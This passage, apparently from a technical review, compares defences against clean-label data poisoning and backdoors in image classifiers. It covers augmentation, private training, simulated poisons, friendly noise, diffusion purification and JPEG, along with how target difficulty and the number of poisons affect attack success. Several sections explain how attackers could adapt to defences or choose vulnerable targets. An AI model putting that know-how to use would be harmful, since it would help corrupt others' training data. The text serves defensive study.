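| Bullseye polytope, Tiny ImageNet from scratch | Yang and colleagues | 40% | 0% | 10 |
| | Han and colleagues | 30% | 30% | 20 |

Han and colleagues tested EPIC and found attack success rates of 0% to 15% across all its CIFAR-10 settings. Branch and colleagues found rates of 10% to 42%, including 27% for a backdoor attack.

Some of these disagreements may be due to chance. One success in 100 trials and two in 20 are not clearly different ($p\approx0.07$), and neither are zero in ten and six in 20 on Tiny ImageNet ($p\approx0.07$). Chance cannot explain the results for bullseye polytope with all layers trained further, because if the true rate were 42%, the 20 straight failures Yang and colleagues saw would happen about once in 50,000 experiments. EPIC's effect on accuracy also differed, with a rise from 92.2% to 92.4% in the tests by Yang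 and colleagues and a fall from 89.8% to 82.0% in those by Branch and colleagues.

The settings are the most likely cause. A user of EPIC has to choose the share of medoids, the length of the warm-up and the interval between deletions, and the right values depend on how the victim trains. Yang and colleagues found that most of the effective poisons were isolated after one pass in transfer learning, where they ran the filter after every pass, but that isolation took 10 to 20 passes in training from scratch. A tester who kept the long warm-up suited to training from scratch for a network that adapts within a few passes would start deleting after the poisons had already taken effect. Branch and colleagues do not report their settings. Their citation for EPIC points to an unrelated paper on serving language models, although their description matches the method.

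## Experiments with defences that change the images or the training

A defender can also keep every image in the training set and try to make the poisons harmless, which avoids having to tell poisons from clean images. This approach relies on the poisons being fragile. An attacker with a small perturbation bound has to find rare pixel patterns that bring an image's gradient close to the one the attack needs, using model weights guessed in advance. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, mapped how well a poison's gradient matches the attacker's goal as its pixels vary. They found that good matches lie in narrow regions, so a small further change to the pixels can spoil the match.

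Because these poisons are fragile, the defender can disrupt them by blending, redrawing or adding noise to the images, or by changing the training rule to alter the gradients. The same fragility makes these defences easy to overrate. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that most changes to the training procedure, even a new learning rate, spoil poisons prepared for the old one. A defence tested only against standard attacks may have succeeded because the attacker had not prepared for it, so adaptive tests matter even more here than they do for filters.

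### Strong data augmentation

Random crops and flips are mild forms of augmentation, the practice of altering training images on the fly. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested four stronger forms:

- Mixup averages two images and their labels, so a blend of 70% bird and 30% lorry gets the label "70% bird, 30% lorry".
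- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area.
- Cutout blanks out a rectangle.
- MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image, in this case four cutouts, and trains on the one with the highest loss.

Blending is meant to smooth the decision boundary. A successful attack leaves the aeroplane in a small pocket labelled "bird", surrounded by correctly labelled images. Such pockets are harder to maintain if the network has to change its prediction gradually between any two images.

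Borgnia and colleagues tested augmentations against gradient matching by training a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 1%, a perturbation bound of 16 and 20 runs, each with a new target. Ordinary mixup cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 45% and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. When they made the attack adaptive by giving the attacker a clean network trained with the same augmentation, its success rate against mixup rose to 72%. Blending four images at a time cut the standard attack's success rate to 5%, but the adaptive attack reached 55%. MaxUp was the most effective defence, with success rates of 5% for the standard attack and 20% for the adaptive one, but it lowered accuracy by six points. The phrase "without an accuracy tradeoff" in the paper's title therefore applies only to the milder augmentations, against which most adaptive attacks still succeeded.

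CutMix is unusual in that the adaptive attack succeeded less often (60%) than the standard one (75%), so the residual success to report is 75%. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix removes a part of the perturbation that the attacker cannot predict, whereas mixup leaves all of it in the blended image, though fainter. Twenty single-model runs can only produce success rates that are multiples of 5%, yet the results include 1%, 77% and 81.25%, so some must come from a different number of models.

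### Clipped and noisy gradients

Differentially private training limits how much any one training image can influence the model. In each step, the defender shortens every image's gradient $g_i$ to at most a length $C$, averages the results over a batch of $B$ images and adds random noise:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\text{noise}\right),$$

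where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Privacy researchers use yet another epsilon, the privacy budget, which is smaller when a single image can affect the result less. It is unrelated to the poisoning rate and the perturbation bound. Private training can also support proofs about predictions, but the figures here are measured success rates.

When a network trains from scratch, the method works but greatly reduces accuracy. In the experiments by Borgnia and colleagues, a little noise left the attack success rate at 77%. Five times as much noise reduced it to 1%, but accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.6%, and an adaptive attack still succeeded 40% of the time. Two later tests with standard attacks showed a similar trade-off. Liu and colleagues measured 5% attack success at 75.7% accuracy, and Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*,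 measured 4% at 76.0%.

In transfer learning, two papers contradict each other. Geiping and colleagues found that bullseye polytope still succeeded on 85% to 100% of 20 targets, even with enough noise to lower accuracy to 70%. Hong and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 7% of 100 targets, with no loss of accuracy. The most likely reason is that the two teams capped gradients differently. Geiping and colleagues capped the gradient of the whole batch, which scales poisons and clean images down together. Hong and colleagues used Opacus, a software library that caps each image's gradient separately. A pre-trained network already classifies most clean images well, so their gradients are small, while a poison that resembles an aeroplane but is labelled "bird" has a large one. Capping each image's gradient would therefore limit mainly the poisons. Neither paper tests this explanation, but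 it is worth checking which version "DP-SGD", the usual name for private training, refers to in a table of results.

### Training on simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, to data poisoning. The defender does not know the target, so the method invents new targets in every batch:

1. Split the batch at random. About three-quarters of the images play the part of poisons and the rest play targets.
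2. Choose a wrong label for the stand-in targets, namely the most common label among the stand-in poisons.
3. Run five steps of gradient matching on the stand-in poisons, using the network as it is at that moment. A real attacker takes about 250 steps but has to work with a substitute network.
4. Train on the whole batch with the original labels.

Over many batches, the network learns to classify both poisons and targets correctly. Plots of its features show that this defeats feature collision because the defended network assigns poisons near the aeroplane to the aeroplane class, despite their "bird" labels. The poisons therefore no longer shift the decision boundary across the target.

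Geiping and colleagues tested the method on 20 fixed combinations of target and poison class, with one attack and one victim model for each. Their attacker first trained a network with the same defence, then used it to make the poisons. In training from scratch, the defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% and accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%. Zero successes in 20 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 17%, but this is much better evidence than the same result against a standard attack. They also tried including the simulated attack when making the real poisons, but this weakened the poisons.

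The MetaPoison result, a fall from 69.5% to 10%, deserves less weight because Geiping and colleagues downloaded ready-made poisons that hadn't been designed with the defence in mind. Another drawback is that the defence lengthened a training run from 16 minutes to over four hours. When Liu and colleagues retested the method with twice as many passes through the data and a standard attack, it again stopped all 20 attacks, and accuracy fell by only 2.2 points.

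### Friendly noise

Liu and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to push poisons out of their valleys. Their defence adds as much noise to each image as it can without changing what the network predicts. For image $x_i$, the defender finds the noise

$$r_i=\arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty\le c}\ D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_i+r)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|r\|_2,$$

where $f$ gives the network's probabilities for the ten classes, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, $c$ is the largest change allowed to any colour value and $\lambda$ rewards larger noise. The defender computes $r_i$ once, after five passes through the data, and then adds fresh random noise to every image on every pass. Both kinds of noise have a size of 16.

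On 20 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, with a poisoning rate of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 0% and accuracy from 93.5% to 91.5%. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for simulated poisons.

Testing parts of the method separately weakens the case for it. Friendly noise alone, at twice the size, left 10% attack success. Uniform random noise between −32 and 32 alone gave 0% attack success and 91.6% accuracy, matching the full method. Liu and colleagues justify the friendly component by citing an accuracy loss of over four points with random noise, but that loss occurred with two other kinds of random noise, while uniform noise lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points.

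An attacker can prepare for the random noise by sampling a new pattern at each step of the optimisation, as poison makers already do with random crops. Liu and colleagues also argue that no attacker can prepare for it, because an image with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible patterns of even the simplest noise, but the attacker does not have to cover them all. They tested noise sampling only with a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent, on 24 poisoned datasets. Preparing for the noise raised the attack's success rate against the defence from 21.5% to 31%, but each figure has a margin of about nine points, so the increase may be due to chance. They do not report an adaptive test with an attack on a single target.

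### Redrawing the images with generative models

Purification replaces every training image with a version produced by a model that has learned what natural images look like. The model should reproduce a bird's shape and colours but not the attacker's pixel pattern.

Hong and colleagues add enough random noise to the images to mask the perturbation, then remove the noise with a diffusion model, which is trained for that task. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ on a scale where colour values run from −1 to 1, so $\sigma=0.1$ is about 13 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, close to the perturbation bound of 16 in their tests. They attacked 100 targets per setting. With $\sigma=0.1$, the success rate of gradient matching against a network trained from scratch fell from 65% to 9%, and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. In transfer learning, the success rate of bullseye polytope fell from 100%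 to 0%, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, tested two purifiers. One is a diffusion model trained only on the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, because repairing slightly damaged images matters more here than generating new ones. The other is an energy-based model, a network $G$ that gives natural-looking images low values. The defender moves each image downhill in small, noisy steps:

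$$x\leftarrow x-s\,\nabla_x G(x)+\sqrt{2s}\;z,$$

where $s$ is the step size and $z$ is random noise. Poisoned images start with higher energy than clean ones. After about 150 steps, a purified poison is closer to the original photograph than to the poisoned version. Stopping there limits the damage to clean images, since more steps keep moving every image away from its original.

PureVQ-GAN, which Branch and colleagues published in September 2025, redraws an image in a single pass, making it over 50 times faster than methods that redraw it step by step. It shrinks a CIFAR-10 image to a grid of 8 by 8 cells, replaces the contents of each cell with the nearest of 512 stored patterns, and uses a second network to redraw the image from the grid. A third network learns to tell redrawn images from real ones, which keeps the results sharp. The grid can hold only 576 bits (64 choices of 9 bits each),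 compared with 24,576 in the original image, so most fine detail is lost, including most of what the attacker added. Branch and colleagues train PureVQ-GAN on the poisoned data itself, so the defender does not need a clean dataset.

The paper reports 0% attack success for both gradient matching and bullseye polytope, with accuracies of 92.8% and 91.4%. It gives neither the number of trials nor the perturbation bound, and reports no adaptive test. The method also redraws the test images, including the target, so the fall in attack success may be partly due to this change after training.

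### The results side by side

All the experiments in the table used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 1%. The perturbation bound was 16 in groups A to D and F to H. Only rows with the same letter are comparable, because they share an attack and a test setup. Figures in brackets are for adaptive attacks.

| Group | Experiment | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gradient matching, from scratch, 20 targets (Borgnia and colleagues) | None | 90% | 92.1% |
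| A | | Mixup | 45% (72%) | 91.5% |
| A | | Mixup of four images | 5% (55%) | 87.5% |
| A | | CutMix | 75% (60%) | 91.6% |
| A | | Cutout | 60% (81%) | 91.6% |
| A | | MaxUp | 5% (20%) | 86.1% |
| A | | Private training, more noise | 1% (40%) | 81.6% |
| B | Gradient matching, from scratch, 20 targets (Geiping and colleagues) | None | 90% | 92.0% |
| B | | Simulated poisons | (0%) | 88.3% |
| C | Gradient matching, from scratch, 20 targets (Liu and colleagues) | None | 75% | 93.5% |
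| C | | Friendly and random noise | 0% | 91.5% |
| C | | Uniform random noise only | 0% | 91.6% |
| C | | Simulated poisons | 0% | 91.3% |
| C | | Private training | 5% | 75.7% |
| D | Gradient matching, from scratch, 100 targets (Hong and colleagues) | None | 65% | 92.3% |
| D | | Diffusion denoising, $\sigma=0.1$ | 9% | 86.5% |
| D | | Friendly noise | 8% | 87.6% |
| D | | Private training | 4% | 76.0% |
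| E | Gradient matching, from scratch, trials not given (Branch and colleagues) | None | 44% | 94.8% |
| E | | JPEG | 0% | 90.0% |
| E | | Friendly noise | 0% | 91.2% |
| E | | PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 90.9% |
| E | | PureGen, energy-based | 1% | 93.0% |
| E | | PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.8% |
| F | Bullseye polytope, frozen features, 20 targets (Geiping and colleagues) | None | 100% | 92.0% |
| F | | Random noise | 90% | 90.5% |
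| F | | Private training, most noise | 85% | 69.8% |
| F | | Simulated poisons | 10% | 88.6% |
| G | Bullseye polytope, frozen features (Liu and colleagues) | None | 100% | 92.1% |
| G | | Friendly and random noise | 35% | 79.4% |
| H | Bullseye polytope, pre-trained network, 100 targets (Hong and colleagues) | None | 100% | 93.5% |
| H | | Diffusion denoising, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0% | 93.3% |
| H | | Friendly noise | 10% | 90.2% |
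| H | | Private training | 7% | 93.9% |
| I | Bullseye polytope, fine-tuning, trials not given (Branch and colleagues) | None | 46% | 89.8% |
| I | | JPEG | 0% | 90.4% |
| I | | Friendly noise | 8% | 87.8% |
| I | | PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 91.5% |
| I | | PureGen, energy-based | 0% | 87.5% |
| I | | PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 91.4% |

The EPIC filter did worse than every defence in groups E and I on both success rate and accuracy.

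Hong and colleagues claim that their defence reduces attack success the most and keeps the most accuracy. It did reduce attack success the most in group H, but in group D friendly noise did slightly better on both measures. The 8% attack success they measured for friendly noise in group D is compatible with its original result of 0% in group C, which rests on only 20 trials.

In Group D, Hong and colleagues also ran Deep k-NN, the nearest-neighbour filter, against the same attack. Only 31 of the 495 images it deleted were poisons, yet attack success fell from 65% to 3% and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.3%. Han and colleagues obtained the same odd combination with that filter, and here too a different training recipe may be the cause. The denoised models had almost the same accuracy, 86.5%. If they shared that recipe, it may explain part of their fall in attack success from 65% to 9%. The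 transfer-learning result does not have this problem, because accuracy hardly changed.

### When more noise stops helping

A defender can usually lower the attack's success rate by accepting lower accuracy, but only up to a point. Hong and colleagues varied the strength of the noise used against gradient matching in training from scratch. The last column below shows how often a model with the given accuracy would mistake the target for the poison class if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

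| Noise $\sigma$ | Attack success | Accuracy | Expected from ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 92.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 86.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 71.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 46.0% | 6.0% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 41.3% | 6.5% |

At $\sigma=0.1$ the attack still works on some targets, since its 9% success rate is well above the background rate. From $\sigma=0.25$ upwards, successes are about as frequent as we would expect from ordinary mistakes, so more noise only makes the classifier worse. The same correction applies to private training in group D, where a model with 76% accuracy would have a background rate of 2.7%, close to the measured 4%.

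Hong and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by starting from a network trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of photographs. With $\sigma=0.25$, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 79.0%, and none of the 100 attacks succeeded. However, starting from this network reduced attack success even without denoising, from 65% to 14% for gradient matching and from 100% to 4% for bullseye polytope, presumably because the attacker had prepared for a different network.

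### What does a costly defence add to JPEG?

JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. It needs no training, runs in a fraction of a second and is built into nearly all image software. Bhat and colleagues included it as a baseline and found that it often did better than the leading earlier defences. Branch and colleagues found that JPEG stopped gradient matching and bullseye polytope completely, while Narcissus, a backdoor attack, still succeeded 1.8% of the time. The version of PureVQ-GAN used for the main results has 300 million parameters, and the success rates of the same three attacks against it were 0%, 0% and 1.6%.

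The gradient-matching and bullseye-polytope tests cannot show that PureVQ-GAN protects better than JPEG, the simplest defence, because attack success was 0% against both. If Branch and colleagues ran as many trials as Bhat and colleagues did, 100 for gradient matching and 50 for bullseye polytope, the true success rates against either defence could be as high as 3.6% and 7.1%. PureVQ-GAN did give higher accuracy than JPEG, by 2.8 points in the gradient-matching test, 1.0 in the bullseye-polytope test and 1.7 in the backdoor test. That gain may justify using it, but it reflects image quality rather than better protection. Attack success also stayed close to zero when PureVQ-GAN's codebook held 64 patterns instead of 512, so the attack was too fragile to show whether a refined version of the defence protects better than a crude one.

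Small perturbations may simply be easy to destroy, in which case a defender should start with JPEG. Alternatively, the attackers may not have prepared for compression. Attackers have overcome random crops, a similar obstacle, by accounting for them while making the poisons. JPEG should be easier to anticipate than a random crop because it always changes a given image in the same way. Its rounding step gives an optimiser no useful gradient, but an attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation.

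An adaptive attack on JPEG would therefore be an informative experiment that takes few resources. If it succeeded against JPEG and a comparable attack failed against PureVQ-GAN, the added security would justify using the larger model. Hong and colleagues found that denoising also defeated most of the attacks they tried, and they interpret this as a sign that current attacks are weak. They ask designers of future attacks to use denoising as a baseline that a strong attack should survive.

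### Larger changes and wrong labels

Noise that hides a change of 16 may not hide a larger one. Hong and colleagues came close to testing this when they limited the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each colour value, which lets the attacker concentrate large changes in a few places. At $\sigma=0.1$, denoising reduced the success rate of gradient matching only from 71% to 54%, compared with 65% to 9% under the usual limit. Raising the noise to 0.25 reduced it to 10% but lowered accuracy by 20 points. The defence worked much better in transfer learning, where bullseye polytope succeeded 4% of the time at $\sigma=0.1$.

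Hong and colleagues also set a generous limit on the total size of the perturbation, between 3.5 and 6.5 depending on the attack. Changing all 3,072 colour values of an image by 16 gives a total size of $\tfrac{16}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx3.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbations therefore had a different shape and may also have been larger, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of shape. Liu and colleagues tested friendly noise at two ordinary bounds, 8 and 16, and it stopped all the gradient-matching attacks at both.

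Purification also offers little protection against a poison with a wrong label. If the attacker adds the aeroplane photograph itself to the training set as a "bird", there is no hidden pattern to remove, and even a good purifier returns a clear picture of an aeroplane still labelled "bird". Liu and colleagues limit their claims to clean-label poisons with bounded changes, and argue that a filter or a human inspector can easily find the others. It would make sense to combine purification with a nearest-neighbour filter, which checks for such conflicts between image and label.

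The closest tests with visible changes use backdoors. Borgnia and colleagues put a small patch on every image of one class. The attack succeeded every time with or without mixup, while CutMix reduced the success rate to 36%, but they ran only four trials per setting. Geiping and colleagues put a patch on 5% of the training images and trained the network on simulated patches of random noise. Success fell from 70% to 30% when the real patch was also noise, but only from 80% to 66% when it was a small logo. Simulating patches cut from other photographs reduced both success rates to about 26%. Training on simulated attacks evidently protects best when the simulation resembles the real attack, and the defender cannot check whether it does.

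### Transfer learning with fixed features

Defences that change the training procedure have little they can alter when only the last layer is trained. If the frozen features already place the poisons around the aeroplane, even a gentler procedure still trains that layer on 500 images labelled "bird" in the same region. In group F of the table, private training hardly helped and random noise stopped only two of the 20 attacks. Simulated poisons reduced the attack's success rate to 10%, but only in their strongest setting. When only half or a quarter of the images in each batch served as simulated poisons, the attack still succeeded 70% and 90% of the time, respectively.

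The protection in that experiment came largely from the features. Geiping and colleagues trained the feature extractor with simulated poisons, then trained the last layer in the ordinary way on poisoned data. The attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 100% for an ordinary extractor. A company that publishes pre-trained networks could therefore partly protect its users, even if they take no precautions.

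In most of these tests, the extractor was trained on the same CIFAR-10 images that the victim later used. In the one test with an extractor trained on CIFAR-100, simulated poisons reduced the success rate of the convex polytope attack only from 90% to 40%. The published margins of error imply about ten trials, so the attack's true success rate under this defence could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

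Friendly noise gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that, with this defence, bullseye polytope still succeeded 35% of the time and feature collision 30%, and accuracy fell by 13 points. When Hong and colleagues retested it, bullseye polytope succeeded 10% of the time and accuracy fell by three points. Hong and colleagues describe their transfer setting as fine-tuning a pre-trained network, so more layers may have been updated during training.

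A frozen extractor should weaken purification less than it weakens other defences, because purification changes the images before the network computes any features. The fall from 100% to 0% under diffusion denoising is consistent with this, if the extractor in that test was frozen.

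## Experiments that vary the target and the poisoning rate

Most of the defences described so far still let some attacks succeed. A residual success rate of 10% could mean that attacks have a one-in-ten chance of working on any target, or that they always work on one target in ten and never on the rest. Geiping and colleagues warned in 2020 that some target images and some pairs of classes are easier to poison than others, but considered it infeasible to test all the combinations. Xu and colleagues have since run enough attacks to measure these differences, and looked for ways to predict them from clean models alone. They tested no defences, but they varied the number of poisons, which gives a rough idea of what happens when a filter removes only some of them.

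### Differences between targets

Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 100 photographs of aeroplanes with each of the nine possible poison classes, at a poisoning rate of 1%. They trained eight victim models for each of the 900 pairs of photograph and poison class. The average attack success rate was 78.94%, but few pairs were close to it. The attack succeeded in all eight runs for 528 pairs (58.67%) and in three or fewer for 157 pairs (17.44%).

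In a random sample of 20 of these pairs, a tester would expect the attack to succeed every time on about 12, fail most of the time on three or four, and have mixed results on five. A defence could therefore reduce the average success rate from 79% to 59% without protecting any of the pairs on which the attack always succeeds, if it protected all the others, which were already harder to attack.

### Predicting difficulty from clean models

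Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) measures how reliably clean models classify a target over the whole course of training:

$$\text{EPA}(x_t)=\frac{1}{JE}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_t,\theta_{j,e})=y_t\big].$$

Here $\theta_{j,e}$ is the weights of network $j$ after $e$ passes through the clean data, $\hat y$ is the network's predicted label, and $y_t$ is the correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tester trains three networks for four passes each. One labels the aeroplane correctly after every pass, another only after the last three, and the third only after the last two. The EPA is 9/12, or 0.75, even though all three networks are right at the end. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 networks and 40 passes, so each score is an average of 4,000 predictions.

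EPA does not depend on the poison class, but two other measures do. The poisoning distance, $\delta$, is how far the weights of a clean network have to move before it gives the target the poison class. Starting from clean weights $\theta_c$, Xu and colleagues follow the gradient $g$ for the aeroplane with the label "bird":

$$\delta=\min\{s>0:\ \hat y(x_t,\theta_c-s\,g)=y_p\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta_c),y_p\big).$$

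The search doubles $s$ until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval until it is no wider than 0.0001. If the network labels the image "aeroplane" at $s=0.10$ and "bird" at $s=0.11$, then $\delta$ lies between those values. Despite its name, $\delta$ is a step size, so the distance the weights move also depends on the length of $g$, which varies between targets.

The budget lower bound, $\tau$, estimates how many poisons the attacker would need to keep the weights at the new point, $\theta_p=\theta_c-\delta g$. The idea comes from *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which deals with attackers who want training to end at a particular set of weights. Training comes to rest only where the gradients of the clean images and the poisons cancel out. If the clean images pull strongly away from $\theta_p$, the attacker needs many poisons,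 because each one can pull only so hard in the other direction. For the last layer of a classifier with $c$ classes, this gives

$$\tau=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\langle\theta_p,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta_p)\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)}\right\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on the clean images and the angle brackets mean that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and summed. $W$ is the Lambert function: $W(a)$ is the number $w$ for which $we^w=a$. The denominator is the most that any single poison can contribute against the clean images, whatever it looks like. It is about 1.10 for ten classes. If the numerator is 0.0022, then $\tau$ is 0.002, or two poisons for every 1,000 clean images, which is about 100 poisons on CIFAR-10.

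The lower bound $\tau$ applies to one set of weights, but any weights that make the model classify the aeroplane as a bird will serve the attacker, so an attack may succeed at a poisoning rate below $\tau$. Attacks can also fail at rates far above it. For the pairs of classes that Xu and colleagues list, the average $\tau$ lies between 0.04% and 0.34%, yet many attacks at a poisoning rate of 1% failed. The measure is useful only for ranking targets and poison classes by difficulty.

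All three take little compute compared with running attacks. The same 100 clean networks are used for every image in the test set. For one target and all nine poison classes, computing $\delta$ from one clean network takes 1.3 seconds and computing $\tau$ takes about 30 seconds.

### Attacks on easy and hard targets

To test EPA, Xu and colleagues took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each CIFAR-10 class. They attacked every image with all nine poison classes and trained eight victim models for each pair of image and poison class, for a total of 72,000 runs. Images with a high EPA were harder targets in every class. For aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded in 47.28% of runs on high-EPA targets and 93.83% on low-EPA targets.

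The attack's success rate varied widely across three photographs of cars. It succeeded in 16 of 72 runs on a car that clean networks almost always recognised (EPA 0.9988), in 65 runs on one with an EPA of 0.6775, and in 71 on one with an EPA of 0.0275.

Clean networks classified the last car correctly in only about 110 of 4,000 predictions, so the attacker had few correct predictions to change. A clean model already assigns some low-EPA targets to the poison class, but the 1,135 screened-out pairs cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all of them were low-EPA, spread evenly over the classes, and counted as successes, removing them would lower the figure for aeroplanes only from 94% to about 92%.

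A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues addresses the objection more directly. They compared two groups of aeroplanes with "bird" as the poison class, and admitted aeroplanes with low EPA only if the finished clean model gave the correct label a confidence above 0.98. The attack succeeded 47% of the time in the group with an average EPA of 0.996, and 91% of the time in the group with an average of 0.925. The finished models' confidence was, if anything, slightly higher for the second group (0.9999 against 0.9985). An aeroplane that networks learn late or intermittently can thus be an easy target even when the final model classifies it with high confidence, and a defender who checks only that confidence would miss the vulnerability.

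Low-EPA targets were also easier to attack in transfer learning, where Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean run ended up classifying correctly. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of high-EPA targets and 94.7% of low-EPA ones. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%, so even a weak attack can be a real threat to some images.

This also changes how to read bullseye polytope's low success rates against models trained from scratch, which were 1% to 3% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. When Xu and colleagues used the attack against a VGG-13 network trained from scratch, it captured none of the high-EPA targets and almost none of the medium-EPA ones, but it succeeded in 66% to 69% of runs on low-EPA targets. The sample was very small and may include targets that clean models already misclassified. Even so, an attack that fails on nearly all randomly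 drawn targets may work quite well on a few chosen ones.

The choice of poison class also affects how often the attack succeeds. For birds, gradient matching succeeded 60% of the time with the least effective poison class and 84% with the most effective. For cats, the range was only 92% to 99%. Xu and colleagues checked whether $\delta$ and $\tau$ were lower for the more effective class, as they should be. Each measure was lower for eight of the ten target classes. The exceptions were horses and cats for $\delta$, and horses and dogs for $\tau$. Random guessing would get eight or more right about 5% of the time, so this comparison alone is modest support for the measures. Within the high-EPA and low-EPA groups, however, ranking targets by $\delta$ or $\tau$ separated easy targets from hard ones better than ranking them by EPA.

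### How success depends on the number of poisons

Xu and colleagues then reduced the number of poisons for dogs, which are generally easy targets, making a new set of poisons at each rate. All the figures are multiples of 1/80, which is consistent with ten targets per group and eight victim models per target.

| Poisoning rate | Poisons | High-EPA dogs (hard) | Low-EPA dogs (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
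| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.75% | 375 | 96.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks succeed almost equally often on easy and hard targets, because the attacker has more poisons than either requires. The difference grows as the rate falls. Cutting the number of poisons from 500 to 50 reduces success on hard targets from 96% to 26%, but on easy ones only from 99% to 66%. Lowering the rate from 0.5% to 0.25% makes almost no difference to easy targets.

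Some of these gaps are uncertain because there are so few targets. At 250 poisons, the groups differ by 22.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 12, so the gap could be due to chance. At 50 poisons, they differ by 40 points with a standard error of about 14, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

Another series of experiments used the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring images in the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased success on the hard targets from 64% to only 73%, with a peak of 78% at 2%. At 5%, the attacker controls 2,500 images, half of the poison class. On the easy targets, 50 poisons succeeded 70% of the time. Choosing an easy target therefore helped the attacker about as much as using 50 times as many poisons.

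Neither series includes a run with no poisons. Clean networks rarely classify the lowest-scoring images correctly, and some of their wrong labels may happen to be the poison class. A run at 0% would show how many of the successes at 0.1% the attacker caused.

On ImageNet, the attack by Geiping and colleagues succeeded in 80% of trials with a poisoning rate of only 0.05%, a perturbation bound of 8 and a network trained from scratch. In a dataset of about 1.28 million images, that rate still amounts to about 640 poisoned images, roughly half the size of one class.

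### Surviving poisons and residual success

These figures suggest why a defence can remove most of the poisons and still leave the attack working on many targets. Suppose that target $t$ falls whenever at least $k_t$ poisons remain in the training set, and that a filter removes a share $r$ of the original $P$ poisons. The residual success over $n$ targets is then the share of targets whose threshold is no higher than the number of survivors:

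$$R(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[k_t\le(1-r)P\big].$$

The thresholds differ widely between targets, so the attack's success rate falls gradually as the filter improves. If all targets had the same threshold, the success rate would drop from 100% to zero once the filter removed enough poisons.

The dog experiment can serve as a rough model of a filter faced with 500 poisons. A filter that removes half of them leaves 250, which still succeed against 96% of the easy dogs and 74% of the hard ones. A filter that removes 90% leaves 50, which succeed against 66% and 26%. If half the targets are easy and half are hard, the attack still succeeds against about 46% of them after the 90% filter. Removing the surplus achieved little because the attacker began with more poisons than most targets required.

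A fixed threshold fits the easy dogs better than the hard ones. With 50 poisons, the success rates of individual easy dogs had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced about 17 points if all ten had been equally vulnerable, so attacks on some of them evidently still succeeded nearly every time, while attacks on others rarely did. For the hard dogs, the standard deviation was 22 points, not far above the 16 that chance would produce. The hard dogs seem to have shared a moderate risk that varied from one training run to the next.

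An important limit of the model is that Xu and colleagues made each set of 50 poisons to work as a set of 50, unlike 50 survivors from a set of 500. Once a filter deletes most of a set, the combined gradient of the rest may no longer point in the attacker's intended direction, and the attack would then be weaker than the table suggests. However, Geiping and colleagues match gradients in small batches, so groups much smaller than the full set should already be reasonably well aligned with the attacker's goal.

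Which poisons survive may matter more than how many do. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports that only about 40 of the 500 are effective when a network trains from scratch. If so, deleting half of the 500 at random would leave about 20 effective ones, and the attack could well fail, whereas the dog experiment suggests it would hardly weaken. Losing half should weaken the attack even more in transfer learning, where it needs nearly all its poisons.

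The filter tests by Han and colleagues support both views to some extent. Hardly any attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 after SAGE removed nearly all the poisons, but most gradient-matching attacks also failed after EPIC left nearly nine in ten poisons in place. The number of poisons left therefore cannot fully explain whether an attack succeeds.

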